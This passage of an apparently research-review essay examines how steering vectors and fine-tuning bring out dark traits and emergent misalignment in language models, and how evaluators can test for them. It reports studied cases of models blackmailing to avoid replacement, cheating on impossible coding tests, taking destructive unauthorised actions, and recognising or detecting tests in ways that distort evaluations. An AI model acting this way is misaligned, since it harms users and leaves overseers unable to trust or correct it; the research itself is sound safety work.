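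LoRA's rank setting limits how many independent directions the change to each layer can have. Misalignment fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64. Shifts in the model's activations followed the same order. Rank 1 moved them toward a direction associated with misaligned answers (cosine 0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.10).

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with little room to change adopts an existing character because this is the easiest way to fit the data. With more room, it can learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. The explanation does not apply equally to all data. Training on bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers even under full fine-tuning.

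Lulla and colleagues trained their Llama variants with LoRA at rank 8, within the range where Drake and Eberstadt saw the most spread. But their questionnaire answers state the trait openly, which makes them more like the medical advice than the code, so full fine-tuning might well have given similar results. Running both methods would show whether it does. A dark trait that appeared only at low rank would be weaker evidence about the model, because the method would explain part of the result.

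The results of Drake and Eberstadt's causal tests were more mixed than Nadaf's. When they added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, 2.8 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent. But steering a model away from the direction during such training raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 per cent. This increase occurred in three separate training runs and never occurred with random steering.

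Nadaf's removal and this steering had opposite effects, though they look similar. Removal sets the activations' component along a direction to zero, so training can't use that component. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, and training can compensate by pushing the activations further toward the trait. If an evaluator suppresses a dark direction during fine-tuning and the trait gets stronger, that doesn't show the direction was irrelevant.

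### Evidence against a general villain

The release and role-play explanations both suggest that the altered model has taken on a character, which should show across many subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is more like ordinary learning, with the strongest effects near the training examples. They collected 822 real user prompts and used the original model's activations to measure how far each was from the training data. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave less evil answers to prompts farther from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

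Models that were instructed to be evil without fine-tuning did not show this pattern. On a broader set of prompts, their correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models, but it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Li, Dai and colleagues also averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result, which both tend to make correlations look stronger. Their evidence that fine-tuned models respond to distance is better than their evidence that prompted models never do.

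They also found that different harmful datasets can change a model in different directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

This need not contradict Nadaf, who found that three harmful fine-tunes had moved the model in nearly the same direction, because all three used advice data, for which Li, Dai and colleagues also found close agreement. Code appears in Nadaf's shared subspace because of how the model represents a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, which may differ from how training on insecure code changes the model.

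The dark-trait results fit a general character somewhat better. For instance, Lulla and colleagues' narcissistic variants became more likely to endorse pointless harm in dilemmas after training on statements about other things. But nobody has measured how far apart the dilemmas and those statements are in the models' activations, and the distance might be small.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Evaluators therefore have reason to match answer lengths between dark and control datasets so that the comparison is fair. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately and shows that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ widely in what they do wrong. To decide whether a fine-tuned model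 resembles one prompted to play a villain, an evaluator should compare the two on each behaviour.

### When characters blur together

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 moral statements ten times in each role. Their measure of consistency was

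*R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings)

*R* fell by 75 per cent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. The ratings also became more extreme. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code.

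Other evidence from the same study is difficult to explain as a simple switch to a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated both highly, along with nearly everything else. In Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of 1,000 characters also varied along about 10 per cent fewer directions than before in the final layer. Shifting every character's representation toward darkness by the same amount would not have changed this number. The drop was small in most other layers, and each condition was trained only once.

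Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift toward a dark character and lose the distinctions between characters. Lulla and colleagues' dark variants could have undergone either change. Their extreme questionnaire scores do not show which, because every training answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". A better test would ask a dark variant to play a patient nurse or an honest shopkeeper, several times each. If it has adopted a stable dark character, it should still be able to play these parts, and it should answer consistently when not playing a part. A model that had lost the distinctions between characters would do badly at both.

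### The role-play objection

A model that can write a convincing Iago must represent how Iago thinks, so finding that representation shows only that the model was trained on text about villains. The methods make the problem worse because the contrast data are themselves performances. Berg and Lulla's features come from Llama's answers in two roles, Nadaf's subspace comes from prompts about a reckless speaker, and Lulla and colleagues used a standing instruction that told their models to simulate a profile. On this view, steering acts like an instruction to play a role.

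Some of Nadaf's results support the objection. In one test, Nadaf tried to separate a standing disposition to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad author. If the two were distinct, deleting the disposition should have reduced misalignment far more than it damaged the portrayals. Instead, it damaged the portrayals slightly more than it reduced misalignment, although the test was too weak to rule out a modest difference.

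In another experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions that several harmful fine-tunes had shared. This lowered the probability of misaligned answers, and it also lowered the model's score for portraying a capable bad author on request from 9.31 to 3.50. When random directions were blocked instead, that score was 9.56. In this model at least, fiction and misconduct seem to rely on many of the same internal mechanisms.

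The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, it matters for safety how easily the model ends up in the role. Someone who receives manipulative advice is no better off because the model was only playing a manipulator. The concern is whether small changes of the sort that happen in practice can make the character appear when nobody has asked for fiction. Emergent misalignment worries people for this reason, since a developer who fine-tunes a model on careless code may get a malicious character without asking for one.

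For *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer everyday questions about health, careers and cars under an evil system prompt, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers without that prompt. Both models became much more malicious on other questions, while their general knowledge scores hardly changed. They also fine-tuned models on a mix of 500 evil answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 normal answers that did not. These models behaved almost normally until the phrase appeared. A prompt could already produce the evil character used to create the data, so the training changed the propensity to show that character, although Su and colleagues describe character as something a model acquires in fine-tuning.

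The reply holds only to the extent that the change was small and natural. Amplifying three features to just below the point where the output breaks down is neither small nor natural. Training on 36 questionnaire answers is a small change but not a natural one, because no developer would choose the most Machiavellian answer to every item by accident. Both experiments show that the model can take on the dark character, but the role-play objection still largely applies to them.

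Betley and colleagues' educational control suggests a further test. In a related technique called inoculation, researchers train a model with an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour implies less about the model's own character, and then test the model without the instruction. Inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75 per cent to zero in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment. Lulla and colleagues' standing instruction may have worked in a similar way, since it presented the dark answers as an academic simulation, so their models could also be tested without it. If the dark scores fell sharply, the models had probably learned to perform when told to, but if the scores stayed high, the training had changed how the models behave by default.

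### What the "light" variants show

Lulla and colleagues' light variants, which learned the opposite answers, provide the simplest check on the idea of hidden malice. The table compares them with the dark variants on the SD3, using the corrected baseline of 2.51. The last column divides each change by the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale.

| Variants | Average SD3 score | Change | Share of the available range |
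|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 3.74 | +1.22 | 49% |
| Light | 1.89 | −0.62 | 41% |

Relative to how far each could move, the light variants moved almost as far as the dark ones. This suggests that a few dozen training answers can shift these models' self-descriptions in whichever direction the trainer chooses. It is weaker evidence that the models were already callous, because the same reasoning would imply that they were also already exceptionally kind.

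The comparison depends partly on the scale. If each score is treated as a share of the distance from 1 to 5 and converted to log-odds, the dark change is 1.27 and the light change is 0.75. A more ordinary explanation for the remaining gap than a dark tendency is that safety-trained models already give many of the light answers, so training on the light examples changes them less. An evaluator could test this on a model with public weights by measuring how well it predicts both sets of answers before training.

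Berg and Lulla's steering experiment looks less symmetrical. Steering toward the dark features raised the SD3 score by 0.75, while steering away from them by the same amount lowered it by only 0.05, partly because narcissism rose in both directions. On the vignettes, the unsteered model already scored close to the minimum, so its score had little room to fall. Suppressing a manipulation feature is also a poor substitute for amplifying a kind one. A fair comparison would amplify, by an equal amount, the features most active in the kind character's answers.

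A harmless trait that is as unusual for an assistant as callousness, such as gloominess or superstition, would be a better control than kindness, which is close to how the model already behaves. An evaluator could choose several such traits that the model is about as likely to show as callousness before the intervention. They could then write equally informative training sets for all the traits and check whether callousness consistently needs less training or steering than the others.

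## Testing agents, and models that notice the steering

A steered model answering a questionnaire can only give dark answers, but a steered agent can send a threatening email or delete somebody's files. Agents also face deadlines, repeated failures and threats of replacement, and this pressure may lead a model with no callous disposition to cause harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has steered agents in such situations, but mostly with vectors for emotions instead of dark traits, so its experiments provide only indirect evidence about the Dark Triad.

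### How desperation changed blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, twelve on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the fiftieth word or piece of a word, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is

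*v* = (mean activation, stories about that emotion) − (mean activation, stories about all the emotions)

They then removed the directions that account for half the variation in emotionally neutral text. Unlike a persona vector, which contrasts a trait with its opposite, an emotion vector contrasts one emotion with all the others. The "desperate" vector should therefore represent what distinguishes desperation from emotions such as fear or sadness.

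To check the vectors, the researchers gave the model messages in which a user reported taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, although almost nothing in the message changed except the number. They also had the model choose between activities, two at a time, from a set of 64, and converted its choices to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

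The steering results matter more than the finding that emotions can be read from the activations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the reading test on similar stories with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Averaging these vectors over a story identified the correct one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. An emotion read from the activations may therefore reflect little more than the words in the text. This objection doesn't apply to experiments in which adding a vector changes what the model does.

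In one such experiment, the model works as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme responses, including one in capitals that said the choice was blackmail or death.

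The same two vectors also affected cheating. The researchers gave the model coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, such as summing a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a trick that would satisfy the tests, and subsided once the trick worked. Adding the "desperate" vector made cheating more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

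*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, found changes in the same directions, but they were small.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| "Calm" added | 82% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |

The starting rate was so high that there was little room for an increase. Subtracting "calm" raised the log-odds by about 0.5, which would take a model from 22 to about 32 per cent. With 100 runs per condition, none of the three differences from the unsteered rate would be distinguishable from chance. The replication therefore only weakly supports the original finding.

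### A desperate model can look like a callous one

The Dark Triad traits are supposed to be fairly stable, so a callous person should be callous even when calm. The emotion vectors represent something much more temporary. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a story character's feelings, and found no lasting emotional state for the assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. If a vector for a passing state can increase blackmail, blackmail under steering is not good evidence of a callous disposition.

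When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated more often, with obvious outbursts. Steering it toward "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Someone who read only the transcript could easily mistake that reasoning for Machiavellian calculation.

The "anger" vector also shows why the choice of outcome matters. A moderate dose increased blackmail, but at a high dose the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. A test that counted only blackmail would record an improvement, although the executive was arguably worse off. The strategic harm at the moderate dose resembles Machiavellianism in theory, and the impulsive harm at the high dose resembles psychopathy. The SD3 has trouble separating those two traits, so recording what an agent does with its leverage might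 separate them better than a questionnaire.

An evaluator can look for a dark-trait disposition by testing the agent when it is not under pressure. If a dark-trait vector increases blackmail when the agent has seven minutes left before its replacement, but has no effect when the agent could gain a small advantage by exploiting a colleague, the vector may be strengthening a response to threat. Increased harm in both situations would fit callousness better. Most of Berg and Lulla's vignettes involve little pressure, such as taking credit for a team's work, which somewhat supports a dark-trait interpretation. Retaliating for a public insult is an exception, since anger could explain it. Adding "desperate" and "angry" vectors of the same length to the controls would help settle such cases.

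### When calm did harm

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, usually published when the model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared five days after the emotion study and contains a result that seems to contradict it. The researchers collected real coding sessions that contained a destructive action taken without proper permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked to delete or overwriting another developer's work. They cut each session off just before that action, then steered an early version of Mythos Preview as it continued.

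| Vectors added | Stopping to think | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less often | More often |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More often | Less often |
| Careful personas ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More often | Less often |

Anthropic measured each effect as the rate when adding the vector minus the rate when subtracting it, so any disruption equal in both directions cancels out. The pattern also appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in a similar session, while the negative and careful ones were less active.

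The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. In the blackmail scenario, the model reasons about a threat, and calm may make the threat seem less urgent. The destructive actions tended to happen when the model did not stop to think, and calm made it stop less often. Other findings from the two models agree. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, which fits the idea that unease makes a model more careful. In Mythos Preview, desperation also built up over repeated failures and dropped once the model cheated.

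A vector's label therefore does not reliably predict its effect, even when the vector comes from a careful contrast and the label describes it accurately. An evaluator who chose "peaceful" as a harmless control for a dark-trait vector would have picked one that causes harm in this setting. In many of the destructive actions, the agent met an obstacle and acted without asking first, with no ill will toward anybody.

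*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's representations do not qualify as emotions because they do not reorganise processing as emotions do in animals, for example by speeding up decisions. The Mythos Preview result looks like a partial exception, since the vectors changed how often the model paused before acting. Evaluators can use that result without settling whether the vectors are emotions.

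### When more of a bad feature produces a refusal

Amplifying a feature for bad conduct can also make a model behave better. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign its code and began searching a running program's memory for them. Anthropic steered it with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means instead. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate dose increased the bad behaviour and higher doses led mostly to refusals, all well below the doses at which the text broke down.

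Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and a negative judgement of it. Weak steering may evoke the idea of the act, while stronger steering triggers the negative judgement. If Berg and Lulla's "manipulation and control" feature works this way, the negative judgement could explain why scores on their deception vignettes did not change, and weaker steering might have produced more deception than stronger steering. The averages they published at two steering strengths do not test this for individual vignettes.

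Estimating disruption by averaging the effects of adding and subtracting a vector would also give a misleading result in this case. Both directions reduced the search, so the calculation would count the shared reduction as disruption, although the model was refusing in one case and taking an ordinary route in the other. Evaluators need to read the answers as well as count them to see this difference.

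The training that follows pretraining doesn't always suppress bad behaviour either. Anthropic had both the pretrained model and the finished one continue records that stopped just before a misaligned action. The finished model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is rough, because the records came from trained models and may already have contained subtle misbehaviour for the pretrained model to continue. Still, if steering brings out cheating, it may be amplifying something that later training added rather than something safety training had held back.

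### Dark traits in later system cards

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers steering against the model's awareness of graders and evaluations. The work on the model's internals in the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 consists of reading activations without changing them. These two cards and the Mythos Preview card list no test that steers the model toward Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, though other developers may have published one.

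The closest substitutes, a psychiatric interview and a capability test, measure something else. A clinical psychiatrist who interviewed Mythos Preview for Anthropic reported a relatively healthy personality organisation and high impulse control. Those findings would count against psychopathy in a person, but a model's interview answers are just another self-report. In September, Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range for a higher level of concern about harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and the targets were simulated. Even a conclusive result would have measured the model's ability to manipulate people rather than its propensity to do so.

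Reading activations may be the most useful of these substitutes, because it avoids the side effects of steering. In one training episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria for its score. An evaluator could monitor features like this during ordinary agent work and check whether they are active before harmful actions.

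### Models that detect the steering

Researchers who run steering experiments usually assume that the model cannot detect changes to its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report such changes and name the concept that the steering vector represents. The best of them, Qwen2.5-32B, reported the steering in 95.5 per cent of trials with concepts absent from its training, and named the concept in 71.2 per cent. It raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before fine-tuning, it had reported steering in only 7.9 per cent of trials. The rate for Llama-3-70B rose from 1.7 to 86.9 per cent.

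Their theory predicts that detection depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = *α* · √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

Here *α* is the dose, *v* is the vector and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If *v* has length 1, and the variation along it has a standard deviation of 2 and is uncorrelated with variation in other directions, the ratio is *α*/2. A dose of 1 then moves the activations by half a standard deviation, which normal variation would easily hide, while a dose of 8 moves them by four standard deviations. Gemma-2-9B showed the sharp threshold that this predicts, detecting almost no cases at a dose of 0.5, 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2.

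The trained models noticed only some kinds of interference. Gemma detected at least 64 per cent of vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training, even when the researchers had computed them by a different method. It detected no more than 9 per cent of vectors that pointed in other directions, and no random ones. The training vectors represented concepts such as "London", and the researchers added each one at a single position in the prompt. The models might or might not detect a vector for callousness added at every word of the answer.

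Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward chosen wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded more often after detection training in all five, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because the untrained models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as a success, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the chosen wrong answer.

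The training also damaged the models. Without any steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after the training, up from 1 per cent before. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that these models did not resist steering, but it does not show that detection and resistance are unrelated. A model with the same amount of fine-tuning on another task would be a fairer comparison. Evaluators should also avoid running a dark-trait test on a copy trained to detect steering, because the copy may be less safe than the original.

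### How detection could distort a result

Suppose that a model detects the steering with probability *q*. If *h* is its rate of harmful answers when it does not detect the steering and *h*ₛ is the rate when it does, the evaluator sees

observed harm = (1 − *q*) · *h* + *q* · *h*ₛ

The table uses Gemma's detection rates and invented rates of harm. In one version, the model behaves perfectly whenever it detects the steering. In the other, it takes the steering as a cue to play a villain and gives harmful answers 90 per cent of the time.

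| Dose | Detection | Harm without detection | Observed, if it behaves well | Observed, if it plays along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 40% | 18% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% | 4% | 88% |

A model that behaves well when it detects steering would produce a false pass, seeming safer as the dose rises even though the vector itself is doing more harm. A model that plays along would produce an exaggerated failure, because much of its harmful behaviour would come from recognising the experiment. Nobody has shown that a model does either in response to dark-trait steering, and the models in *Steering Awareness* showed no sign of resisting the steering. But the example gives another reason to prefer low doses, where detection is hardest. Asking the model after some steered runs whether it noticed anything unusual would give a rough estimate of *q*, though a model may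 detect steering without reporting it.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some models correct themselves under steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered answers and gave a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

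Llama may have been reacting to the off-topic text rather than detecting the steering. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of one of these off-topic answers, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction, and the steering mainly made corrections rarer and less successful.

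The relevance of the text after the restart is harder to explain. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no text to build on and 30.4 when they followed a relevant passage of the same length. Text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may help, or the model may have some internal means of resisting the steering.

Berg and Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B, but recovery could hardly have affected their ratings, because a model has no room to restart in a one-digit answer. Recovery matters more for written answers and agents. If a steered model starts to draft a manipulative message and then retracts it, a judge who looks only at the final version will record a pass even though the vector had its effect, while a judge who counts any harmful passage will record a failure even though the model would not have sent the message. Evaluators should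 score the first attempt and the final result separately. For an agent, they also need to know whether it restarted before or after taking an action it could not undo.

At the rates in this study, recovery would hide at most about four failures in 100. But telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent, so an agent instructed to check its own work might recover more often than the same model in a plain chat.

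McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward harmful behaviour. A callous answer to a question about a colleague is still on topic, so it might not trigger a restart. But safety training may make a model more likely to object to cruelty than to an odd remark about body positions. An evaluator could investigate this with their unsteered-copy test, giving the copy the first half of a steered, manipulative answer and checking whether it continues the answer or retracts it.

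### When the model recognises a test

A model can also work out from the scenario alone that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos Preview's activations as well as in its text. In simulated conversations and tasks from Anthropic's automated audits, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, and in most of those the model did not mention it. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, the figure was about 0.3 per cent.

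Rates of silent awareness were high in scenarios about shutdown, agents with a lot of freedom in high-stakes situations, and agents that discover wrongdoing. The blackmail scenario has nearly all of these features, and so would many agent tests for dark traits. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between how well the model behaved in such scenarios and in others, but this doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had thought the scenarios were real.

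To investigate that, the researchers steered an early version away from its internal representations of being in a test. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly overall but stayed below the unsteered rates of two earlier Claude models. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, the behaviours closest to the dark traits, changed little. As controls, the researchers used vectors from pairs of unrelated sentences, which had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance.

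Mythos Preview may behave slightly better when it recognises a test, in which case ordinary evaluations would slightly understate the risk. But the steering may instead have weakened refusal, which would also increase cooperation with misuse. The control vectors don't rule this out, because they may overlap less with the refusal direction than a vector about tests and monitoring does.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse. In September, Anthropic described cases in which an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 seemed to represent its environment as fake and recognise a test of whether it would refuse, yet complied anyway. In other cases, it seemed to recognise that someone had deliberately given it a chance to take an unauthorised action, and it took the action. The researchers inferred this using a tool that translates activations into text. They applied the tool mainly to transcripts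 that monitoring had already flagged, so the cases do not show how common the pattern is. If a model blackmails a fictional executive because it thinks nobody is real, the result is weaker evidence of callousness than it seems. The model may still be dangerous, since it can mistake a real situation for a simulation.

For a dark-trait test of an agent, the evaluator could run each scenario in four conditions: without steering, with the dark-trait vector, with awareness of testing suppressed, and with both interventions. If the harm rates are *H*₀, *H*_D, *H*_A and *H*_DA, then

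interaction = *H*_DA − *H*_D − *H*_A + *H*₀

A clearly positive result would suggest that awareness had been hiding some of the dark-trait vector's effect, while a clearly negative result would suggest that awareness had been adding to it. Applying both interventions pushes the activations further than either does alone, so that condition needs its own control, in which the evaluator suppresses awareness and adds a random vector of the same length as the dark-trait vector.

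## Acting on and reporting a result

Once a dark-trait vector has outperformed its controls, an evaluator can use it to compare versions of a model, watch for the trait during later training, or train the model against it. Most of the evidence for these uses comes from vectors for "evil", sycophancy and similar traits, so it applies only indirectly to the Dark Triad.

### Comparing versions at a fixed dose

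A developer who updates a model could steer the old and new versions by the same amount and check whether the new one gives fewer callous answers. That amount should be relative to the size of each version's activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that activation sizes differed by a factor of about 80 among the four small models they studied in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Versions of one model should differ much less.

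The evaluator must also decide whether to reuse the old vector. Zeng and colleagues left open whether a map of a model's traits still holds after fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026) mapped directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and behaviours such as evil and sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and copies misaligned by fine-tuning, and vectors from the original models still worked on the copies.

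Even so, an old vector may have less effect on the new version only because the direction for the trait has changed. To find out whether the model has really become more resistant, researchers can extract a fresh vector from the new version and test both vectors on both versions.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues set a useful precedent for comparing copies of a model from different points in pretraining. They measured each copy against its own unsteered baseline. A failed extraction should not count as a score of zero, and where they could not extract a vector, they recorded whether the answers were incoherent or coherent but lacking the trait.

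An update can also hide a problem without fixing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful data, adding harmless fine-tuning or using inoculation hid emergent misalignment from general tests. The models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data, so a test of a repaired model should include such prompts.

### Monitoring the trait during training

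Running behavioural tests on every saved copy of a model during training is expensive. Nghiem and colleagues read the activations instead. Before fine-tuning, they extracted a direction *d* for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and calculated

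change in trait = (average now − average before training) · *d*

A statistical model then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. The researchers fitted it on four training datasets and tested it on three others, counting a copy as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

| Monitor | Dangerous copies missed, of 217 | Safe copies flagged, of 251 |
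|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 4 | 5 |
| Seven traits, ridge regression | 36 | 53 |
| "Evil" vector alone, ridge regression | 8 | 64 |

The strong result in the top row comes from the best of three statistical methods. With ridge regression, a simple linear method, the seven traits missed more dangerous copies than the "evil" vector alone. But the "evil" vector would raise about 26 false alarms for each true one if only one copy in 100 were dangerous. The random forest's five false alarms all came in runs that later became dangerous.

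The monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the model crossed the threshold in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is therefore most useful for deciding when to run the full behavioural tests.

The monitor also needed recalibration when conditions changed. A monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22 per cent of dangerous copies under full fine-tuning. On a larger Qwen model, the random forest missed all of them until the researchers refitted it to that model, after which it missed 16 per cent. The monitor failed on models that started out misaligned, and recalibration did not restore reliable detection. This failure matters most after a positive dark-trait test, because the monitor measures change from a starting model that may already be misaligned.

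None of the seven directions is a dark trait, so evaluators would have to calibrate a dark-trait monitor separately and would probably need some training runs that produced the trait. The share of missed copies rose to 68 per cent when the calibration data included no dataset that made all four models dangerous.

### Why deleting "evil" can backfire

Aneja and colleagues found that deleting a harmful direction can do harm, though it seems an obvious repair. They tested directions for social valence (roughly, good versus bad attitudes toward others), including an "evil" persona vector. Deleting such directions raised misalignment above 40 per cent, while amplifying them kept it below 3 per cent.

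The second result looks paradoxical because a persona vector normally points toward the trait, so amplifying an "evil" one should make a model worse. "Amplifying" here most likely means pushing in the benign direction. Anyone comparing studies of an "evil" vector has to check which direction is positive in each.

Deleting a direction has the same effect whichever end is positive, so the sign does not explain that effect. Suppose kind answers average −4 along the direction and evil answers average +4. Deletion moves a well-behaved model from −4 to 0, halfway to evil, but improves a badly misaligned model by moving it from +3 to 0. Zero also need not be neutral. If the two averages were −6 and −2, deletion would push every answer past the evil average. Differences in the starting point or in where zero falls may be why deletion hurt in this study but eliminated misalignment in Nadaf's, although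 the models and directions also differed.

A direction built from kind and evil answers may also combine a harmful component with a protective one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes SAE features that became less active when GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. The strongest of them seems to represent the assistant's usual explanatory tone. Amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers. But subtracting many of the best protective features from the original model caused little misalignment.

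Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that steering with single features for bad characters could make up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misaligned answers. An evaluator can therefore try to suppress the harmful features or restore the protective ones, but deleting a direction that mixes the two may remove both.

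### Adding the trait during training to prevent it

In preventive steering, researchers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations while the model trains on suspect data, then stop adding it when training ends. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training tends to build less of it into the weights. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on openly evil answers. The model's evil score was 91.7 out of 100 after training without the vector and 33.3 after training with it. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95 per cent.

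To find out why this works, the researchers measured which way training pushed the activations. Ordinary training on the evil data pushed them further toward evil, and adding the vector reversed the push. This only partly explains the protection, because removing that part of the training signal weakened the protection but did not eliminate it.

Steering also blocked about half of a harmless habit. When all the evil answers were in capital letters, an undefended model learned to write 99 per cent of its text in capitals, while the steered one reached only 51 per cent. Stronger steering blocked more of both the capitals and the evil. The protection also depended partly on context. Most of the remaining evil disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, so testing only under a new prompt could make the defence look better than it is.

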